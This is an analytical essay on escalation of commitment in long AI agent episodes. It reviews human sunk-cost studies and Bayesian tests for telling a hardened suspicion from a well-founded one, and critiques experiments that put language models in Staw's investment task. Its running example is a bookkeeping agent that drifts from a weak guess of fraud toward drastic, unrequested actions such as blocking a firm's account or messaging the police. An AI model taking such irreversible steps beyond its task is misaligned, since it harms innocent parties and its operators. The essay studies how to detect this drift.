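# Escalation of commitment and drift toward drastic action in long AI agent episodes

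## What counts as escalation in an agent's episode

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly on one task, sometimes for hundreds of steps, with access to tools such as a web browser or an email account. Escalation of commitment, a term from organizational psychology, means continuing or enlarging a course of action because one has already chosen it or invested in it, despite evidence against it. Psychologists first studied it in managers and investors. More recently, people have asked whether agents do something similar, and whether it can end with an agent reporting someone to the police or sabotaging its own task, but they often use "escalation" to mean several different things.

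### How an agent runs

The program starts by sending the model a text that contains the instructions and a description of the tools. The model replies, usually with brief reasoning followed by a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as open a file or run a search. The program carries out the request, adds the model's reply and the tool's result to the end of the text, and sends the whole text back for the model to write its next step. This continues until the model produces a final answer or the program stops it. An episode is one run of this process, from the first instruction to the last action. The text that the model reads at each step is its context.

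In the usual setup, the model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during an episode. Only the context and any files the agent has saved carry over from one call to the next. The context serves as the agent's memory, and the agent wrote much of it. When the context grows too long, many programs replace the older part with a summary, which is usually also written by a model. This step is called compaction.

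Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile its March bank statement with its ledger. At step 14 the agent finds no invoice for a $48,200 payment to a consulting firm and writes, "No invoice. Possibly fraudulent, check later." It works on other entries until step 310, when it finds a second payment to the same firm and has to decide what to do.

The agent's guess from step 14 is still in the context, word for word. The format marks which passages the model wrote and which came from a tool, but nothing forces the model to give its own guess less weight than the bank statement. The guess may also have steered the search. An agent that guessed fraud might look up the firm's directors and never open the folder of scanned invoices. The tool results would then be skewed toward fraud as well, and deleting the guess would not correct them.

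### Persistence, certainty and severity

Three things can go wrong in this episode, and they don't have to go wrong together.

The agent may persist in a failing approach. Suppose it matches payments to invoices by amount alone, and the method keeps producing false matches. It patches the rule repeatedly, though starting again with invoice numbers would be quicker. This is escalation of commitment in the strict sense, and it can happen without the agent suspecting anyone.

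The agent may become more certain without new evidence. It calls a payment "possibly fraudulent" at step 14, "the fraudulent payment" at step 150 and "the fraud" at step 290, though it has opened no relevant document in between. The second payment at step 310 is new evidence, but a consulting firm on a monthly retainer would also receive a second payment.

Or it may choose increasingly severe actions, such as adding a line to the final report, then emailing the finance director, then blocking the firm's account, then messaging the police. The last two are drastic actions, meaning steps that are hard to undo and go beyond what anyone asked the agent to do. Unlike the other two forms of escalation, increasing severity isn't an error in itself. If the agent had found forged invoices along the way, a stronger response would be justified. An agent can also take a drastic step within minutes of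 starting, when it has too little history for past commitment to explain much.

Persistence, unfounded certainty and severity each need a separate test. To detect persistence, one compares the agent with a newcomer who faces the same situation but made none of the earlier choices. To detect unfounded certainty, one compares the probabilities the agent states at two points with no relevant evidence between them. To assess severity, one needs a ranking of the available actions and a record of what the agent knew when it took each of them. A result on one doesn't establish the others, and the research on humans deals mostly with persistence.

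### Staw's two investments

The psychologist Barry Staw introduced the idea of escalation of commitment in 1976 with an experiment on business students. Each student played a senior executive at a company with falling earnings, read ten years of figures for its two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, and gave one of them $10 million for research. Five years later in the story, half the students learned that their division had recovered while the other declined, and half learned the reverse. All of them then split $20 million between the two divisions. A comparison group skipped the first choice and read that someone else had made it.

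*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) gives figures for the 119 students in Staw's study who had made the first choice themselves. Those who got bad news put 64.8% of the new money (about $13.0 million) into their original division, and those who got good news put in 46.0% (about $9.2 million). The gap was smaller among students who had inherited the decision, so Staw concluded that personal responsibility drives the effect.

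Armstrong and colleagues also point out that the case materials didn't contain enough information to work out which division would earn more in future, so a student could defend either choice. Although the experiment measured whether responsibility affects how people allocate money, it could not establish that they allocated it wrongly.

### Arkes and Blumer's tickets and planes

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. On the standard economic view, it should not affect later decisions. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether it does, using a series of short stories and one field experiment.

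In one story, students imagined they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip, expected to enjoy the cheaper one more, and then discovered that both were on the same weekend and neither ticket could be returned. Only 28 of 61 students chose the trip they expected to enjoy more. In another story, an airline was developing a plane invisible to radar when a competitor brought out a better one. When the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students said they would spend the last million dollars to finish it, but only 10 of 60 said they would spend the same amount when nothing had yet been invested.

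In a follow-up using the plane story, Arkes and Blumer asked new groups how likely the finished plane was to succeed financially. Those who had read that most of the money had already been spent put the chance at 41% on average, and the others at 34%. Past spending was thus associated with a more optimistic forecast as well as with persistence, but Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the forecast led people to continue or the decision to continue produced the forecast.

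In the field experiment, season-ticket buyers at a university theater randomly received no discount, $2 off or $7 off the $15 price. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets each on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

### Why people do it

Staw himself attributed escalation to self-justification. Someone responsible for a bad decision can avoid admitting the mistake by investing more, as though the decision were sound.

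Arkes and Blumer attribute escalation mainly to a desire to avoid waste. Stopping means admitting that the money was wasted, and people dislike both wasting and looking wasteful. This explanation requires less personal involvement than Staw's, and their results on involvement were mixed. When they retold the plane story about a company in the third person, support for finishing fell from 85% to 64%, still far above the 5% who would start such a project from scratch. A similar change to the ski story made no significant difference.

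The loss-framing explanation comes from prospect theory, a model of choice in which each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. The economist Richard Thaler applied it to a man with a $12 ticket to a football game on the day of a blizzard. Let L(x) be how bad a loss of x feels and c the misery of the journey, and suppose the pleasure of the game exactly equals L(c), so that someone with a free ticket would be indifferent. If the ticket buyer goes, he gets L(c) − L(c + 12). If he stays at home, he gets −L(12). Because each further loss hurts less, L(c + 12) is smaller than L(c) + L(12), so he prefers to go. The $12 changes his decision even though it is gone either way. Prospect theory also gives extra weight to losses that are certain, and abandoning a project makes its loss certain.

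Finally, people may escalate because they want to appear consistent, to others or to themselves. People who sign a petition for safe driving are later more willing to put a large sign about it on their lawn, a pattern known as the foot-in-the-door effect. One explanation, self-perception theory, is that people infer what sort of person they are from their own behavior. Arkes and Blumer thought the effect had little to do with sunk costs, because it concerns compliance with someone's request, which sunk-cost cases typically lack. They also doubted that people keep investing because they have concluded they are the sort of person who does. The effect may still be the more useful comparison for agents, because it involves a small act making a larger one more likely, which is closer to rising severity than anything in Staw's experiment.

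### How large the human effect is

The original findings have not replicated well. Armstrong and colleagues moved Staw's case from research spending to advertising and product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 participants, all of whom had made the first choice themselves. In five of the seven, people with bad news reinvested less than people with good news, the opposite of what Staw found, and neither of the other two differences was statistically significant. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) used a Polish translation of Staw's own text, also with 365 participants. Personal responsibility made no detectable difference (p = 0.83), and people gave more to the division that was doing better.

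Staw asked the responsible students to justify their first choice in writing, something like what an agent does at nearly every step, but Białek and colleagues left out this question. However, Armstrong and colleagues kept it and still found little, so the omission probably doesn't explain the failure to replicate. Other replications were less negative. FORRT, an open-science group, lists a 2022 study with a mixed outcome in its replication atlas, and the preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw.

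Sunk costs have had a similar history. In *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, a University of Warwick working paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) object that theater-goers who paid more may have taken the price as a sign of better plays. The ticket seller explained the discounts as a promotion, which weakens the objection somewhat. In their online experiment, 1,806 people bought a ticket to a paid counting task, knowing that the price would be one of $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. Raising the price by $2 made people stay 1.1 minutes longer at a task of about 14 minutes. That is 0.09 standard deviations (one-sided p = 0.054), and the evidence was a little stronger after controlling for demographics. They also varied how long YouTube viewers had to watch an advertisement before 11,328 videos. The longer wait did not increase viewing overall, and more people left before the video began.

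However, *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports evidence of a sunk-cost effect from effort. Participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and were then offered a strictly better one in exchange. Of these, 23% refused, and ordinary attachment to possessions explained only about a third of the refusals. Effort may still matter less than money, and effort is all an agent invests. Bogdanov et al. (2026) describe a series of direct replications that failed to find a sunk-cost effect from mental work.

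People probably do have some tendency to escalate commitment, then, but it is small or inconsistent in their actual behavior and much larger when they answer questions about a story. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed the effect in hypothetical scenarios and its reverse in real choices. Testing a model by giving it a story may therefore not show how it would act in a real episode.

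### Whether it is a mistake

Gwern Branwen's *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that many standard examples of the sunk cost fallacy aren't errors. Switching has its own costs. The amount already spent on an unfinished project also helps predict how much more it needs, and that can be a reason to continue. People who drop every project when a better one appears may never finish any, or learn what finishing is worth. France and Britain kept funding the supersonic airliner Concorde when they knew it was a commercial failure, which looks to Gwern like politics, because the officials who kept it going were serving their own interests reasonably well. Gwern attributes the remaining errors mostly to thoughtlessness, since people do better once someone spells out the cost of continuing.

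Gwern's argument is strongest against the real-world anecdotes, where nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out. It is weaker against the ski trip and lottery ticket examples, where the better option is clear and the chooser learns nothing new from past spending.

### What could carry over to a model

A model has no money or career of its own. Self-justification and the fear of looking wasteful can explain escalation only in someone with a reputation to lose, and loss framing only in someone who finds losses painful. An operator can write such stakes into the instructions, but the model would then be responding to a description of them.

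If these patterns turn up in models anyway, they need another cause, and imitation is the obvious candidate. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), which placed a model in Staw's experiment, suggests that models may pick up the bias from the human writing they train on. This is plausible but doesn't predict much, because human writing includes plenty of stubborn managers and also a century of economics textbooks that warn against sunk costs. A model might avoid the bias when the prompt resembles a business-school exercise and show it when the prompt resembles a proud executive's memo. Another possible cause is that developers reward agents for completing tasks during training. A model that has learned to keep trying will sometimes keep trying at the wrong thing, regardless of what it has already invested.

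Consistency is the explanation for escalation that requires the fewest assumptions about a model. Self-perception theory needs only a record of past behavior and something that draws inferences from it, and an agent's context contains that record at every step. The text that models are trained to continue also includes many documents in which the author sticks to the opening claim.

Gwern's sensible reasons for persisting also apply to agents, without any assumptions about their psychology. An agent two hundred steps into a reconciliation has built tables that it would have to rebuild if it started over. Gwern also cites an argument by the economists Baliga and Ely that people who have forgotten why they began something may reasonably trust that they had good reasons. An agent is often in that position after compaction. If the summary reads "suspected fraudulent payment, $48,200" but doesn't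 mention that the suspicion rested on a missing invoice, the agent at step 310 can't tell how weak the evidence was and could reasonably assume it was stronger.

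## How to tell a hardened suspicion from a well-founded one

An agent that grows more suspicious during an episode may be responding sensibly to new evidence, as the bookkeeping agent does at step 310. Showing that its suspicion has hardened requires knowing how much the evidence justified raising it. Probability theory gives an answer for a single clue, and also for a large batch of episodes in which nobody knows how strong each clue was.

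### What one clue is worth

Suppose that 5% of payments like the one at step 14 are fraudulent. The odds of fraud are then 1 to 19. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a clue:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the clue if the suspect is guilty, divided by the chance of seeing it if the suspect is innocent. If invoices are missing in 40% of fraudulent cases and 20% of innocent ones, the ratio is 2. The clue then raises the odds of fraud from 1:19 to 2:19. The probability nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.5% (2/21), but fraud is still unlikely.

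The result here depends heavily on the starting odds. An agent that treated guilt and innocence as equally likely at the start would put the probability of guilt at 67% after one missing invoice. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, report that Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, severely neglected base rates when estimating an opponent's poker hand. An agent with this fault can be far too suspicious at step 15, before it has any history to defend.

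Whether 9.5% is enough to act on depends on the act. Let B be the benefit of acting when the suspect is guilty and C the harm of acting when the suspect is innocent, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability of guilt, acting has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when

p > C/(B + C)

If a false report to the police does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should be more than 90% sure before making one. If a correct warning in the agent's final report does ten times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the threshold for including it is 1/11, or about 9%. A 9.5% suspicion therefore justifies a line in the final report and nothing stronger.

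The formula compares only acting and doing nothing, but an agent can usually check first. If opening the folder of scanned invoices takes almost no effort, it may be better to look before acting, even at 92% confidence. The threshold for acting can also change while the agent's confidence stays the same. An agent that comes to think a false report does only as much harm as a correct one does good will act at 50% confidence.

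All this assumes that a model's beliefs govern its actions, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) covers 11,000 trials on factual questions, each with an instructed confidence threshold. Predicting the model's behavior from the threshold alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.105, and adding the model's confidence raised it to 0.241. But Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that on one family of logic problems, models adopted a proposed answer in 93 to 100% of cases even though they had correctly rejected it when asked to check it. An experimenter therefore has to record the agent's actions as well as its stated probabilities.

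### Counting one clue five times

By step 310, the missing invoice may appear in the context five times: in the tool result, the note from step 14, two later remarks about "the suspicious firm", and a summary. Only the tool result is evidence about the firm. After seeing it, the agent would write the other four passages whether the firm was guilty or innocent, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1.

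If an agent gives each of the five passages a likelihood ratio of 2, it multiplies the odds by 2⁵ = 32, from 1:19 (5%) to 32:19 (63%). With eight passages, the probability would reach 93%, above the threshold for calling the police, even though the only evidence is one missing invoice.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether models count repeated evidence more than once, using problems with an exact right answer. Each model had to judge a yes-or-no question from six reports, three from each of two sources. Every report was correct 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how far reports from the same source shared their errors. Three reports that are pure copies should count as one, but Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them as about 2.9. Starting from even odds, that weight would produce a belief of 86% where 65% is correct.

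Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did much better. When reports from a source were partly dependent, their weights for three agreeing reports were within about 0.002 of the correct ones. GPT-6 Luna instead stayed too close to its starting probability. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off, so the gap may come from the setting as much as from the model. An instruction to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were copies but hurt it when they were independent. It also hurt Opus and Sol in the independent case, because they followed it and discarded good evidence.

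With ordinary text and no stated error rates, smaller models are bad at discounting copied reports. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models false claims about invented people, backed either by one news report or by three identical reprints from different outlets. Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three. Phi4, with 14 billion parameters, accepted 21% and 90%. A note saying that all the reports came from one wire story made no significant difference for either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, accepted 76% of the claims without the note and none with it.

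An agent's notes are more like a claim reprinted three times by one outlet than a claim reprinted by three different outlets. Metales and colleagues also tested repetition by a single outlet. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, but phi4 still accepted 62%, about three times as many as after a single report. So repetition by a single source can be enough to make some models more likely to accept a claim.

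Unlike these models, the model in *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) rereads its own answers. It answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, and each answer is added to the context for the next. The model gets no new information about the question, so its probabilities should have no systematic tendency to move, but the paper reports drift early in the sequence. Multiple-choice questions are very different from a fraud investigation, but the result shows that a model's own answers can shift its beliefs when nothing else is added.

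### How often a suspicion should reach 90%

In a real episode, nobody knows the likelihood ratio of each clue, so nobody can compute what the agent should believe at step 310. One way around this uses only the agent's stated probabilities over many episodes. It relies on the martingale property of rational beliefs, which means that the average of one's possible future beliefs equals one's present belief. An agent that expects its suspicion to grow already has reason to be more suspicious.

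In the missing invoice example, the agent puts the chance of fraud at 5% before looking. It will find the invoice missing with probability 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 21%, and its suspicion will then rise to 9.5%. In the other 79% of cases, the invoice is there and the suspicion falls to 3.8%. The average suspicion after looking is 0.21 × 9.5% + 0.79 × 3.8% = 5%, the same as before. Beliefs can change a lot in a single episode, but the rises and falls cancel over many episodes.

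Suppose an agent starts each of 1,000 episodes with a suspicion of 5%, and each episode stops when its suspicion first reaches 90%, or at the end if it never does. The average belief at stopping must still be 5%, so the 1,000 final beliefs add up to 50. Each episode that reached 90% contributes at least 0.9 to that total, and none contributes less than zero. So at most 50/0.9, or about 56 episodes (5.6%), can have reached 90%.

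The limit for innocent suspects is stricter. When a calibrated agent states 90% confidence, it is right at least 90% of the time, so at most a tenth of those 56 cases, or about 5.6, involve an innocent suspect. That is at most 0.6% of the 950 innocent suspects. Raising the odds of guilt from 1:19 to 9:1 takes a combined likelihood ratio of 171, and evidence that misleading turns up against at most one innocent suspect in 171, which is the same limit.

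An agent that counts a clue eight times fails this test badly. The invoice is missing in 21% of all episodes and 20% of the innocent ones, and each time the agent's suspicion rises past 90%. A fault this large doesn't take many runs to detect. In 200 innocent episodes, the limit allows an average of 1.2 crossings, and a properly updating agent has less than a 1% chance of producing five or more.

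The 5.6% limit holds only if about 5% of suspects are guilty. The limit for innocent suspects doesn't depend on the share who are guilty, so a developer can run the test on innocent cases alone, but those cases must resemble ordinary innocent ones. Safety testers often write scenarios full of incriminating documents, and an agent that reaches 90% confidence in guilt in most of those may be updating correctly on evidence the testers planted.

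Selective searching is a weaker excuse for a hardened suspicion. It skews what the agent finds, but a rational agent allows for how often innocent firms also produce suspicious-looking facts, so choosing where to look can't raise its belief on average. It can, however, keep the agent from correcting a mistaken belief. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that meets several timeouts, stores the conclusion "API X failed", and avoids that service in later sessions, so it never makes the call that would correct the record. The agent's original error was to treat a few timeouts as a settled fact, and avoiding the service kept it from discovering that error.

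The crossing test, like any test of movement, also passes an agent that says 80% at every step but is right only 30% of the time, so calibration still has to be checked against outcomes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) checked agents' forecasts of their own success this way and found them overconfident late in the run in all four configurations tested. Early in the run, some models were overconfident and others underconfident.

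A related test catches beliefs that swing too much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) states that rational beliefs should move, on average, only as much as they reduce uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). An agent that goes from 5% to 60% and back to 5%, then repeats the swing, has moved a lot but ended as uncertain as it began. If many of its episodes look like that, it is reacting to noise.

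### What the tests have found in models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the martingale property into a measurement of what they call belief entrenchment, the tendency to update in favor of what one already thinks. A second model, GPT-4o, read each step of a model's reasoning and rated how strongly it favored an answer, from 0 to 1. They then fitted a line through the results:

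change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that stronger beliefs tend to gain relative to weaker ones. With M = 0.10, a belief held at 80% gains an average of 5 percentage points more at the next step than one held at 30%.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, on forecasting questions, arguments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions to accept or reject research papers. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the Reddit arguments. Asking the models to think critically barely lowered the score, from 0.075 to 0.072. On forecasting questions, where the answers later became known,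 higher scores were associated with lower accuracy.

Other research on belief updating supports this. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark in which new facts overturn earlier conclusions, found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Extended thinking suppressed the bias.

These findings may explain only part of how a suspicion hardens. A positive slope means that beliefs spread apart. If a model entrenches around the midpoint, a suspicion of 70% will tend to rise and one of 5% will tend to fall. This could explain how "probably fraud" becomes "the fraud", but it less easily explains how a passing guess at step 14 became "probably fraud".

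The slope also misses a general rise in belief. If every belief rose by ten points at each step, M would be zero even though the model was plainly breaking the martingale property. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports such a rise. Ten models debated policy questions over three rounds and privately stated their chance of winning after each speech. The average rose from 72.9% to 83.3%. In another version, each model debated a copy of itself and was told that its chance was exactly 50%. Average confidence still rose from 50% to 57.1%, although two equal opponents can't both become more likely to win. An agent drafting an accusation is in much the same position as these debaters, because it is also arguing for one side.

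Newer models given real data show a different fault, which is overreacting to new results. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose chemistry and protein experiments in batches and saw the results after each batch. A model judge inferred their beliefs from their reasoning. All five overreacted. Their beliefs moved about three times as much on the first batch as on later ones, and then moved back too often.

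Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the measurement. If the judge mistakenly rates a belief too high at one step, the next rating will probably be lower, and the belief will appear to have fallen from a high value. Random errors like this push the score below zero, so a perfectly rational agent appears to overreact. In a simulation of such an agent, the uncorrected score was −0.035. Using the belief from one step further back to predict the change removed the problem and brought the score to 0.002. The five models still overreacted after the correction. These errors can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, because the errors lower the score.

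The two results may well be compatible. He and colleagues studied models reasoning about a fixed question without new evidence, while Akke and colleagues studied models that received new data at every turn. A long episode contains both situations. The bookkeeping agent may grow more confident in its suspicion just by reasoning about it during the 296 steps between the two payments, and then give the second payment too much weight. Both faults would take it past 90% too often. Differences between the models could also explain the disagreement. Neither team tested an agent that was deciding whether to accuse anyone.

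Agents on long tasks don't always become fixed in their views, either. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models for their confidence at each step of web research tasks that often ran to dozens of steps. On one set of hard questions, 86.8% of episodes contained an explicit change of direction, with an average of 8.5 changes per episode. By the last step, confidence had risen by 15 points in the episodes that ended in a correct answer and fallen by 6 in the others. Given success rates of 32 to 50%, that works out to an average rise of roughly one to five points, much less than the debaters showed. But unlike a debater, a research agent can drop a bad lead without weakening its case.

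### More steps, more chances

Drastic actions can become more common in longer episodes without any change in the agent. Suppose an agent has a constant 0.1% chance of doing something drastic at each step. The chance that it does so at least once in n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.5% for 100 steps and 63% for 1,000. A developer who lengthened the task this much might see the share of agents that contact the authorities rise from one in ten to six in ten only because they had more opportunities, and wrongly conclude that long episodes radicalize agents.

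Evidence of escalation has to come from the rate per step, meaning the share of episodes still running without a drastic action that have their first one at the next step. Raw counts mislead. If 200 agents ran for 1,000 steps at a constant rate of 0.1% per step, about 79 would take their first drastic action in the first half and about 48 in the second. The count would fall because fewer agents would reach the second half without having taken a drastic action.

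Mixing different tasks has a similar effect. If half the tasks provoke drastic acts and half never do, the provocative ones drop out early and the combined rate falls over time, even when the rate is flat within every task. This fall could mask a real increase within the provocative tasks.

A rising rate doesn't show what caused the rise. An agent may find its strongest evidence late, or reach the email tool only at the end of the task. To show that the history caused the rise, an experimenter has to hold the evidence and the opportunities to act fixed and change something else about the history.

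### Changing one thing about the history

The most direct test is to give the same evidence to the same model in a fresh context, without the agent's earlier remarks, and compare the conclusions. This can also serve as a remedy. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *BayesBench* with seven open models that watched a series of coin flips and predicted the next one. In one version, each prediction started from a new prompt listing all the flips so far. In the other, the flips arrived one by one in a conversation that kept the model's earlier replies. The smallest models' predictions differed visibly between the two versions, and the gap shrank as models got larger. Separately, the larger models often became far too confident that the coin was biased.

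Akke and colleagues made a similar comparison by removing the table of past results from an agent's prompt but leaving it a statistical tool with the same data. With the table, agents kept choosing experiments close to ones already listed, even though 92% of the time their reasoning mentioned exploring. Without the table, they explored much more widely, though their results were not measurably better. The same models' beliefs overreacted to new data, so an agent can stay close to its past choices without being stubborn in its beliefs.

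However, a fresh context changes several things at once, because it is shorter, has a different layout, and lacks the agent's own words. The next comparison controls for length by replacing the history with neutral filler of the same size. Metales and colleagues used this control to investigate why ten copies of a report persuaded the two small models less than three copies did. To match the length of the ten-copy prompt, they mixed three copies with seven reports about other claims. Llama 3.2's acceptance fell from 71% to 40%, close to the 44% for ten copies, so the longer prompt could explain most of the drop. For phi4, the filler made almost no difference (93%, against 90% for three copies alone), but acceptance fell to 50% with ten copies. Length can't explain that drop, although phi4 sometimes ran out of room before answering when it had many copies to read, and those cases counted as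 rejections.

To test whether ownership matters, researchers can keep every step in the transcript but tell the model that another agent took them, as the IBIS experiment on authorship does. The evidence and length stay the same, so any difference in the model's judgment must come from the attribution. If the model judges a suspect just as harshly when told that another agent did the investigating, it isn't defending its own record. It may still be double counting, because five notes about one invoice are just as repetitive when attributed to another agent.

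The last comparison branches a single episode at different points. An experimenter saves the bookkeeping agent's context at steps 20, 150 and 290, adds the second payment immediately after each, and runs many continuations from each saved copy. If the agent found nothing relevant between those steps, the share of continuations that end in a message to the police should be the same for all three. Every continuation must run for the same number of further steps, because a longer one gives the agent more chances to send the message. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 15% rate with reasonable confidence takes roughly 700 continuations per branch, and the result would apply only to that episode.

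Asking an agent for probabilities during an episode can affect its later judgments, because once it writes "70% likely fraud" it will read that number at every later step. It is safer to ask in a copy of the context and discard the copy afterwards.

The comparisons are most useful together. Suppose the agent contacts the police in 12% of runs with its full transcript, 4% in a fresh context, 5% with filler of the same length, and 11% when the transcript credits the steps to another agent. Length and authorship would then explain very little, and the cause would probably be something in the content of the notes, such as the same missing invoice appearing five times. If the fourth figure were 5%, the results would instead suggest that the cause is the agent's attachment to its own work.

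## Whether models keep backing their own failing choices

The simplest way to test whether a model defends its past choices is to give it the task Staw gave his business students. Barkett and colleagues did this with o4-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They ran 6,500 trials across four studies and concluded that the model normally drops a failing choice, but that group discussion or personal stakes can make it escalate. Their evidence for the first claim is stronger than their evidence for the second.

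### A model as Staw's executive

In Study 1 (2,000 trials), the model went through Staw's two funding rounds, and either it or a predecessor made the first choice. After bad news, the model gave slightly less of the second round's $20 million to a division it had chosen itself (an average of $4.65 million) than to one the predecessor had chosen ($5.18 million), the reverse of what Staw found in people. After good news, the amounts did not differ significantly.

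Whether the results were good or bad mattered far more. The model gave the division it had chosen 23% of the money after bad results and 72% after good ones, whereas Staw's students gave theirs 65% and 46%. In the 500 trials where its choice had failed, the model never gave that division more than $8 million.

Barkett and colleagues describe this as rational cost-benefit reasoning. That goes a little too far. Armstrong and colleagues noted that Staw's case doesn't establish which division is the better investment, so moving money to the last period's winner may be no wiser than staying with the loser. People in the later replications mostly favored the winner too. Barkett and colleagues' study does show that telling o4-mini it had made a choice didn't make it defend that choice.

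### The adviser study

In Study 2, the model advised a vice president who had a plan for the money. The vice president wanted either to stay with the original division, which the paper labels escalation, or to shift to the other one, which it labels rational. The model supported the plan at these rates, with 500 trials in each cell:

| Result of the first investment | Plan to stay | Plan to shift |
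|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.6% | 85.8% |
| Bad | 0% | 12.6% |

According to the paper, the model supported escalation in 520 of 2,000 trials (26%). But in 492 of those 520, it supported the plan to shift. It supported the plan to stay in only 28 of 1,000 trials, all after good results.

The right-hand column is stranger, because the model mostly recommended leaving divisions that had done well, whereas a rational adviser would recommend leaving those doing badly. Someone may have swapped the labels for good and bad results. That would explain the right-hand column, but it would also mean the model never supported more money for a successful division, which is odd too. With or without a swap, the model supported more money for a failing division in at most 5.6% of trials. That fits Study 1, but the table as a whole is not good evidence that the model divests rationally.

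### Two agents deciding together

In 500 trials of Study 3, an earlier choice had gone badly and two agents discussed the money before deciding. When one agent had the final say and the other only advised, 46.2% of trials (115 of 249) ended in escalation. When the agents decided as peers, 99.2% (249 of 251) did.

This would be the most striking result in the paper if the numbers were consistent. The results table gives the average share of money for Consumer Products as 0.462 in the first group, 0.992 in the second and 0.487 overall. The groups are almost equal in size, so the overall average should be 0.728. The two group figures are also identical to the escalation rates, so someone probably entered them in the wrong column.

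Another error may be more serious. The paper states that about 68 escalations would be expected in each group if the hierarchy made no difference. The reported rates imply about 182, and 68 is the expected number of trials *without* escalation. The mistake may be confined to that sentence, but if the two outcomes were also swapped in the main result, the peers escalated in 0.8% of trials instead of 99.2%. Determining which is the case would require the trial records.

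Even if the 99.2% is right, past investment may not be the cause. Every trial involved bad news and full responsibility, so there is no comparison group with good news or an inherited choice. The agents also tended to put most of the money into one division, with an average gap of $12.7 million between the two. Two agents that quickly agree on whichever proposal comes first would produce similarly lopsided splits regardless of past investment. The paper's interpretation seems inconsistent, because its discussion counts Study 3 as an example of rational decision-making and then describes its result as perhaps the most concerning.

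### An executive with something to lose

In Study 4, the model played an executive whose career and money depended on the underperforming Division A. Across 2,000 trials, it put an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, or about $34.5 million, into that division. In more than 97% of trials, it gave Division A at least 60% of the budget.

Barkett and colleagues compared the 69% with an even split, but there is no reason to think the model would split the money evenly without the persona. In Study 1, it gave its own failing division 23%. The increase suggests that the persona had a large effect, though the case and the budget also changed.

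It is also unclear whether this is escalation of commitment. An executive whose income depends on Division A has a selfish reason to fund it even without any earlier investment, so the model may simply have played a self-interested manager well. The study didn't test the same persona without an earlier investment, so we can't tell whether that investment had any effect.

The 2,000 trials also contain less information than one would expect from so many. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%. The model must therefore have given one of those two figures in at least half of the trials, and a mixture of the two comes close to the reported average. Running the same prompt another 2,000 times would mostly produce the same two answers, so we would learn more by varying the persona and the case.

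Study 4 still matters for people who deploy agents, because operators write personas for them. An instruction such as "you are the lead engineer who championed this design" could make an agent defend the design. But the operator can delete that instruction, and its effect has nothing to do with how long the agent has been running.

### Tests that change who made the decision

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 30 biases, with 1,000 test cases for each bias. In their escalation test, the model reads about a past management decision and some evidence that it was wrong, then rates how strongly it intends to change the decision, from 0% to 100%. To test the effect of ownership, the model is told in one version that it made the decision and in the other that someone else did.

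GPT-4o scored 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model sticks with its own decision more than with someone else's. A model would get that score if its intention to change was 44% for its own decision and 50% for someone else's. The effect is small compared with GPT-4o's scores for anchoring (0.60), where an irrelevant number shifts the answer, and framing (0.48), where a change of wording does.

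On average, the models leaned strongly in the opposite direction from two related biases. Status quo bias is the preference for leaving things as they are, and the disposition effect is people's habit of selling winning investments too early and holding losing ones too long. Malberg and colleagues interpret both results as a preference for change. These models are now old, but even they had no general tendency to stick with what they already had.

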